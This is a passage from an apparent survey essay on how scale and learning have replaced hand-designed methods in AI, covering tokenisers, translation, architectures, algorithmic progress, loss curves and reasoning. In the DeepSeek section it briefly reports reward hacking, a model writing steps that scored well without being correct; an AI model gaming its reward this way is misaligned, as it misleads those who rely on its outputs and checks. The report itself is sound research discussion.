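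Without a tokeniser, a model has to read bytes, the units in which computers store characters. English text has about four bytes per token, so the model has about four times as many steps to process. But tokenisation makes spelling tasks oddly hard, because a model that receives "lower" as one or two numbers isn't given its letters. Tokenisers also favour the languages they were built on. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and users usually pay by the token.

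Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reads bytes and groups them into patches of varying length. A small separate model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction is uncertain, often at the start of a word. The large model runs once per patch, so it uses little compute on predictable word endings. At 8 billion weights and with equal training compute, the Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1% on a set of standard tests, against 60.0% for the same kind of model with a tokeniser. On a spelling test it scored 99.9%, against 1.1% for the model with a tokeniser. Longer patches could cut the compute needed to run it by up to half, with a small loss of quality.

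H-Net (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) does without the separate model and learns where to place the boundaries during the same training that teaches it to predict text. It can also group the groups again. With two levels of grouping, it matched a tokeniser-based Transformer twice its size. The advantage was larger where the usual tokenisers work badly. On a Chinese test of common sense it scored 66.3% against 59.9%, and on DNA it needed about a quarter of the data.

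These tests used models far smaller than the leading ones. Still, H-Net's lead grew during training, which is consistent with the idea that the tokeniser limits performance. Both designs rely on a newly invented way of grouping bytes, not just a larger model, so a tokeniser that gave way to either would count as replaced rather than absorbed. People would also still choose some settings, such as the average length of a group.

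### Languages with little text

Hand-written dictionaries and grammars matter most where there is little text to learn from. In the 2025 WMT contest, the best system for translating English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5 out of 100. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) argues that enough text is unlikely to appear for many such languages, so waiting for a larger training run is not a solution.

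One alternative is to put the reference works into the model's prompt. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tried this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia. Without reference works, the language models of the time scored close to zero on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Given a grammar book, a word list and example sentences, the best model scored 44.7 when translating into English. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6.

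Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. The book therefore helped translation mainly as a source of data, and the improvement isn't good evidence that the model learned grammar from it. Dictionaries have limits too, because many words have several meanings and a list of them isn't enough to determine which one applies.

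Researchers have since tried to make the explanations more usable. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives the model the dictionary entry, example sentence and grammar passage closest to each word, and prompts it to reason through them. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) goes further and generates the reasoning from parsed sentences and grammar rules. The reasoning builds the full translation by combining each word with the words that depend on it, much as the old pipelines did.

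Complete rule-based translators also survive. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes one from Polish into Silesian, with 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules, some of them from a dictionary compiled before 1904. The method suits closely related languages like these because most sentences need few structural changes. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists another for Northern Sámi, whose developer combined existing dictionaries and adapted existing rules.

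Rules can also generate training text for a neural network. Alnajjar, Hämäläinen and Rueter (2023) used a rule-based translator to create training examples for Moksha and Erzya, two related languages of Russia, and trained a multilingual network on them. On real text, the network did somewhat better than the rule-based translator. Stockfish's first network also did better than the old formula whose scores it was trained on.

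## Network designs and training methods: new ideas or more compute

The neural networks that overtook phrase-based translation in 2014 were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), also for translation, and within a few years nearly all new language models used it. Both designs get their weights from training and neither contains a grammar, so hand-written knowledge of language can't explain why the Transformer did better. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is therefore a good case for asking how much of the progress in language models came from new ideas and how much from compute.

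### How an LSTM and a Transformer read

An LSTM reads text one token (roughly a word) at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers. At each token it calculates three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i sets how much new information g to add, so the new memory is f × (old memory) + i × g. The third gate sets how much of the memory to use in the output at that step.

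In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". The network could mark the plural subject by setting one number in its memory to 1 when it reads "keys". If the forget gate is 0.9 at every later word, this number falls to 0.66 by "cabinet", four words later, and would fall to 0.005 after 50 words. Training can move the gate closer to 1, and at 0.99 the number would still be 0.61 after 50 words. But the memory has a fixed size and has to hold everything that might matter later in the text.

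Instead of keeping a running memory, a Transformer calculates three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier words. Suppose the query for "cabinet" scores 3 against "keys", 1 against "cabinet" itself and 0 against the other four words. The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "keys" a share of 75%, "cabinet" 10% and the others about 4% each. It then adds up the words' values in these proportions. The result comes mostly from "keys", so it helps the network predict "are". The match would be just as good if "keys" were 500 words back, though the shares would then be split among more words. Because the comparison ignores word order, designers also give the network a code for each word's position.

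An LSTM can't process the thousandth word of a training text until it has finished the 999th, because it needs the memory from that step. A Transformer layer makes about 500,000 comparisons for the same thousand words, but none of them depends on another, so a chip can do them at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they have thousands of small arithmetic units. The advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt, but not to generating text, which a Transformer also does one token at a time.

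### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran the networks badly. The chips that eventually ran them well were GPUs, which came from the video game industry. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. According to Hooker, another group did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

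Sutton recommends methods that keep improving with more compute, but Hooker argues that which methods can use more compute depends partly on the chips that companies happen to sell. She expects the problem to get worse, because chips designed specifically for today's networks make it more expensive to try anything else.

Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours reduces the influence of hardware, because a design then gets no credit for keeping more of the chip busy. Hardware can still have an indirect effect, since researchers spend more time tuning designs that run quickly.

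### What individual changes are worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used rose about ten-million-fold over the same period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates of a similar pace, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months.

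These estimates come from comparing models that differ in many ways, and newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could make the estimated progress about ten times smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. They tested the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

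The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, would give a 21.7-fold total, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other changes from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, cut the compute needed about twofold. Better data cuts it up to threefold, and better tokenisers about 1.6-fold. All the changes they examined, including these three, account for about a 76-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

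### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that small experiments miss most of the benefit. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text, tuned each design's learning rate the same way, and fitted a scaling law to the best results. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that loss falls as C^-0.067 for the LSTM and C^-0.093 for the Transformer, where C is compute.

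The small gap between these exponents matters more as compute grows. When a Transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match the improvement. In the experiments, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, the gain is about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change in architecture. Droppo and Elibol (2021) had also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition.

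By contrast, the later improvements to the Transformer give close to a constant saving, worth about the same factor at every budget, as in the invented example of general systems. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main changes since 2017 at once, the exponent was -0.089, nearly the same as for the modern version. They also found no clear difference in exponent between the optimisers Adam and SGD.

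A second large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, ten times the compute means a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

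Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained with about the same compute on only 300 billion tokens.

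The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules nearly agree at the small compute budgets where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but they diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 1.3 × 10^22 operations for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, their formulas for the Kaplan rule give a model with about 50 billion weights trained on about 43 billion tokens, while those for the Chinchilla rule give about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule reaches the same loss as the Kaplan rule with 3.7 times less compute.

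Researchers devised the Chinchilla rule after measuring larger models, and it replaced a worse rule that researchers had also devised. It did not change the network itself. Developers now deliberately depart from the rule because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that, for this reason, the leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

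Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted curves to the 2023 budget and multiplied the gains together. The table therefore gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain in compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
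| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

All the networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. The largest training run took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by a factor of more than 50,000. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The two scale-dependent changes account for the largest share of the gain in all these cases, so the ranking is much more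 reliable than the total.

The Kaplan rule's exponents were wrong partly because they came from small models, and the exponents here could be wrong for the same reason. The comparison used a plain single-layer LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012. A two-layer version did worse at every size, but Gundlach and colleagues left out later variants such as xLSTM and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They also couldn't verify which sizing rule most developers followed, so the 3.7-fold gain from the change applies to developers who had followed the Kaplan rule.

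If the reconstruction is roughly right, the largest single gain came from a new invention, the Transformer. Someone who had kept the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute by 2023, so the Transformer replaced the LSTM, and more compute alone didn't close the gap. But the gain also depended on scale. At 10^16 operations, all the changes together may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. A small group whose budget never grew may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of new algorithms.

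Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget and invented nothing, its gain over an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold. Comparing each year's model with an LSTM would therefore suggest rapid algorithmic progress when only the budget had grown.

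Patel and Han exclude the LSTM by starting their comparison in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a Transformer. They trained models on different combinations of the best public design and the best public text collection from each year up to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, six years of better text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better designs. This fits the finding that most design changes since 2017 have been small.

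Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on designs mattered little. They think its main purpose was to make larger runs possible, because training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. An experiment at 10^19 operations can't measure that benefit, and it may exaggerate the benefit of carefully selected text, since a small model has less spare capacity for poor documents than a large one.

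### The loss curves of 2026

Leading AI companies rarely publish the measurements needed to repeat these comparisons on their own models, but OpenAI released some on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that most AI techniques make use of intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a network to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large dataset. Pachocki proposes that companies use pretraining loss to compare models and agree on safety limits, and he gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5.

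*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also known as log-perplexity. For each token in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on.

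Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the right token therefore grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the change than in the three years before it. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

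Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute would have made progress slow down, not speed up.

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute it already had. gw isn't certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation that any alternative must improve on.

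Catch-up would explain both the flat and steep parts of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was released nearly three years earlier. The exception between them was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, offers a partial check, because a company that never stalled should have less catching up to do. Each company uses its own data and units, so the curves' shapes can be compared but their heights can't (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. This supports catch-up as the reason for much of OpenAI's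 sharp break. Both companies may also have had a smaller speed-up, which a backlog at OpenAI would not explain.

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o in 2024. If a new tokeniser cuts the same text into 90 tokens instead of 100, each token carries more of the text and the average loss rises by about 11%, even if the model is no worse. An uncorrected change could make the curve up to 2024 look too flat, but it can't have caused a sharp fall in 2026. More code in the training data could have caused that fall, since the test text is code.

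Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better designs or data.

### When loss and ability disagree

The fall in loss did not bring a matching jump in test results. METR finds no break in the early 2026 trend of two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one of its own. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index had already begun to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving.

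Reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for much of this mismatch. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that trained much longer on reasoning by trial and reward. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Larger pretraining runs therefore can't have caused most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

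That explains how scores could rise while loss stayed flat, but not why the trend in scores stayed the same when loss fell rapidly. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a hypothesis to explain this, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. Benchmarks usually allow this, so scores depend on both this skill and good prediction. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly at using many output tokens and its 2026 models mainly at prediction, scores could rise steadily throughout.

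A model could be very capable without having a low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. They also list another weakness of the measure, which is that nobody knows what loss a perfect predictor would have. A given reduction in loss might therefore be most of the improvement still possible or only a small part of it.

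### Can training methods be learned?

People invented the LSTM, the Transformer and both sizing rules. Sutton's advice to build in only meta-methods suggests that machines should find such designs and rules through search and learning. Researchers have tried this with network designs since at least 2016. *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), from Google, used an evolutionary search to improve on the original Transformer, but the search started from a human design and mostly rearranged known parts.

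A stronger case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program needs a rule for changing itself after each experience, and people normally write that rule. Under one such rule, the program predicts its future reward and becomes more likely to repeat an action if the result was better than predicted. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a second network learn the rule instead, a method they call DiscoRL.

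The second network receives a record of a game-playing program's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets. Training then moves the program's choices and predictions towards those targets. Many copies of the program learn different games using the same second network, which the researchers adjust so that the copies earn more reward. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so their use can develop through this process.

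The rule that DiscoRL learned from 57 Atari games outperformed the leading hand-written rules, including MuZero's, on those games. It also outperformed them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used to learn the rule. Learning from more games, and more varied ones, improved the rule further, as Sutton would expect of a general method. DiscoRL has therefore absorbed much of the work of designing learning rules, which researchers had done by hand for decades. Researchers still chose both networks, the measure of distance from the targets, and some of the predictions. Published recipes for training language models continue to use hand-written rules such as PPO and GRPO.

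Optimisers, the procedures that turn a measured error into changes to the weights, are also still designed mostly by people. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, also adjusts each step for the recent size of that effect. Gundlach and colleagues found SGD much less stable than Adam and could hardly scale it with more than 128 examples per step, a difference that is easy to miss when measuring only compute.

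Google researchers have also tried to automate the design of optimisers. Their VeLO (2022) is a network that learned to act as an optimiser by training many small models, but it did less well on much larger ones. Lion (2023) came from an automated search through short programs, and its developers then simplified the result by hand. Keller Jordan and his collaborators designed Muon, the best-known recent rival to Adam, without automating the process. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared such optimisers with a carefully tuned Adam in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as Adam for models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion, so their benefit shrinks with scale, unlike that of the Transformer, which grows.

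Language models might invent new methods themselves, as human researchers do, by reading, proposing ideas and running experiments. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different selections and measuring the results. Most of the recent gains at small scale also came from changes to the training text.

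If AI systems take over the design of training methods, compute could still limit how useful their inventions are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether software progress could accelerate itself while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. Past rates of progress may be a poor guide, because developers usually tried new methods with more compute than before, which made scale-dependent methods look better.

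Davidson thinks the distortion is probably small, because AI companies likely measure progress every few months and compute grows little in that time. As a hypothetical example with a one-year gap, suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and that the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. With only the 2025 budget, the new methods might match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The Transformer's measured curve suggests a correction of similar size, since tripling the compute raises its gain over an LSTM by only about 50%. A company could measure the distortion for its own methods by training a small version of each new model on the previous year's budget, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the results.

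## Reasoning: prompts, candidate ranking and proof search

From about 2022, researchers wrote procedures for using language models that were already trained, because the models often failed at problems that took several steps. These procedures specified how a model should lay out its working, how many attempts it should make and which attempt to trust. Each procedure was based on a human idea of how to reason. Within about three years, models were learning to do much of this in training.

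### Prompts, votes and trees

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it answers a word problem immediately, it must fit all the arithmetic into the computation for a token or two. Writing down intermediate results first lets it use them in later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got models to do this by putting eight questions with handwritten worked solutions before the real question. In one question from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included worked solutions, it subtracted 20, added 6 and answered 9.

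Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 8-billion-weight version did slightly worse than without it, because small models wrote fluent but illogical working. Extra computation alone did not explain the gain. When the large models wrote a row of dots instead of working, they did about as well as with no working at all. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace the worked examples in the prompt.

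A second procedure was voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had PaLM answer each question 40 times with some randomness and took the most common final answer. This works because correct lines of reasoning tend to end at the same number, while incorrect ones tend to end at different numbers. Voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

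Voting fails when the right answer is in the minority, so other researchers trained a second model to judge the attempts. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in solutions as right or wrong, and trained a scorer on these marks. The scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with 69.6% for voting, when selecting from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem.

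*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) went further by putting a language model inside a tree search, much like those in chess programs. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program continues from the highest-rated ones, here with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. People chose what counted as a step, how many positions to keep and how to ask for the ratings.

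### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning without any of these procedures. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering, but did not specify how to reason. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt could earn one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the format.

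The training rule, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others on the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each earns 1, ignoring any reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

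Over 10,400 training steps, the model's first-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its results, went back after mistakes and tried other approaches, although nobody had programmed these habits or shown it examples of them in this training. The model had met such habits before, however. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models.

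The older procedures could not have achieved this by using more compute. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o with 16 votes used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, and still solved far fewer. The attempts are separate, so a later one can't correct an earlier one. The trained model has therefore absorbed the procedures for organising reasoning, but this took a new training method as well as scale.

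The results of reinforcement learning depended on model size. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but as their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% when it was instead trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

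### OpenAI's two olympiad programmers

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains the best-documented comparison between a hand-written procedure and trained reasoning. The comparison uses the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students have ten hours to solve six hard programming problems. Each problem has subtasks worth separate points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

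For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and built a selection procedure around it. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. People split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate text for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs per subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives this figure per problem.)
3. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and to check that they were valid. The system ran every candidate on 256 such inputs and grouped candidates with identical outputs into clusters.
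4. The system ranked the clusters using a trained quality score, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. The team set the penalties by simulating past olympiads.
5. The system submitted the top candidates in rotation, starting with the hardest subtasks. Once it had solved a subtask, it discarded candidates for larger subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

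In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting fifty random candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-made ranking procedure added 57 points. OpenAI then dropped the procedure and allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, and the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had thus written programs that could score 206 points more than a random selection, and the ranking procedure gained little more than a quarter of those points.

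OpenAI later ran a more general model, o3, on the same problems. It received each problem whole and made 1,024 attempts, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64 points within the normal limit. o3 often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then used it to check the outputs of its fast program on small inputs. This check, which nobody had programmed, does part of the job of steps 3 and 4 inside a single attempt.

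Ratings on the contest website CodeForces show how much each stage contributed there. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection procedure | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

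Selection added 407 rating points. Of these, 285 came from the simplest rule, which rejects any program that fails the examples printed with the problem, and the other 122 came from clustering and re-ranking.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the procedure, because OpenAI also gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. The version of o3 that was tested on the olympiad problems had more recent training data too, though that data ended before the contest. The results show that a better-trained model can outscore o1-ioi without the procedure. The procedure might still have raised o3's score further, but OpenAI reports no score for o3 with it.

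Selection also survived in a simpler form, since people chose the rule of submitting the 50 longest of 1,024 attempts. On CodeForces, where OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, a trained scorer picked them from 1,162 attempts by o3. For one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including one, but the scorer's first pick was correct. The ranking rule was now learned, but the system still generated many candidates and ranked them.

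The full procedure can still help a model that won't be retrained. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined large-scale sampling, clustering by behaviour, ranking and round-robin submission. With these steps, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b reached gold level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

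### Step scoring and tree search at DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried to train its model with two of the older procedures and gave up on both. The first used a scorer for individual steps. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right. Models marked the steps unreliably, and people could not mark enough of them. The language model also learned to write steps that scored well without being correct, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to prevent this took extra compute and complicated the process.

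The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek tried because of AlphaGo's success. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a sentence can continue in far more ways, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also needed a second network to score unfinished solutions, as AlphaGo's value network scores positions, and DeepSeek could not train one well enough for it and the language model to keep improving each other.

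These were early experiments at one company, and DeepSeek warns that they don't prove the approaches unworkable. It found step scorers useful for ranking finished answers and tree search useful with an already trained judge, but neither worked in its large-scale training. Voting among repeated answers still raises DeepSeek-R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so the trained model has not absorbed all the benefit of repeated attempts.

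### What step-by-step prompts still add

If a model reasons unprompted, asking it to reason should make little difference. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 doctoral-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Compared with asking for a direct answer, "Think step by step" raised the average scores of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by 2.9% and 3.1%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3%. The prompted answers took 20–80% longer. Older models not trained to reason gained more, up to 13.5%.

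Such comparisons can understate the value of reasoning itself, because many models write out their working even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off. Asked for only the final answer to competition maths problems, the model still wrote a long reply 79% of the time. A step-by-step prompt scored only 2.7 points higher than this answer-only prompt. When the researchers began the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, which left no room for working, the step-by-step prompt's advantage was 16.0 points. Written reasoning therefore still helps a lot, even though the instruction to produce it adds little.

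Handwritten examples in a prompt can now make a model less accurate. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small 2024 model trained for mathematics. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples, and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. They suspect that imitating someone else's style and format distracts the model, and they compare such prompts to the hand-designed features of early machine learning. DeepSeek also found that examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse. But Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size to Mathstral, improved from 67.3% to 81.4% with the plain instruction to think step by step.

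A reasoning prompt can also make a large difference to a newer model. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that one raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of a spatial reasoning test, while the older Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points. At the hardest level, most of the freely downloadable models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because the added reasoning kept them from finishing their answers in the required format. Users still have to test the prompt on their own model and task.

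### From AlphaGeometry to ordinary language

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) must prove their answers, so checking a final number is not enough. The first strong systems were specialised and used formal languages, where a program can check each step of a proof.

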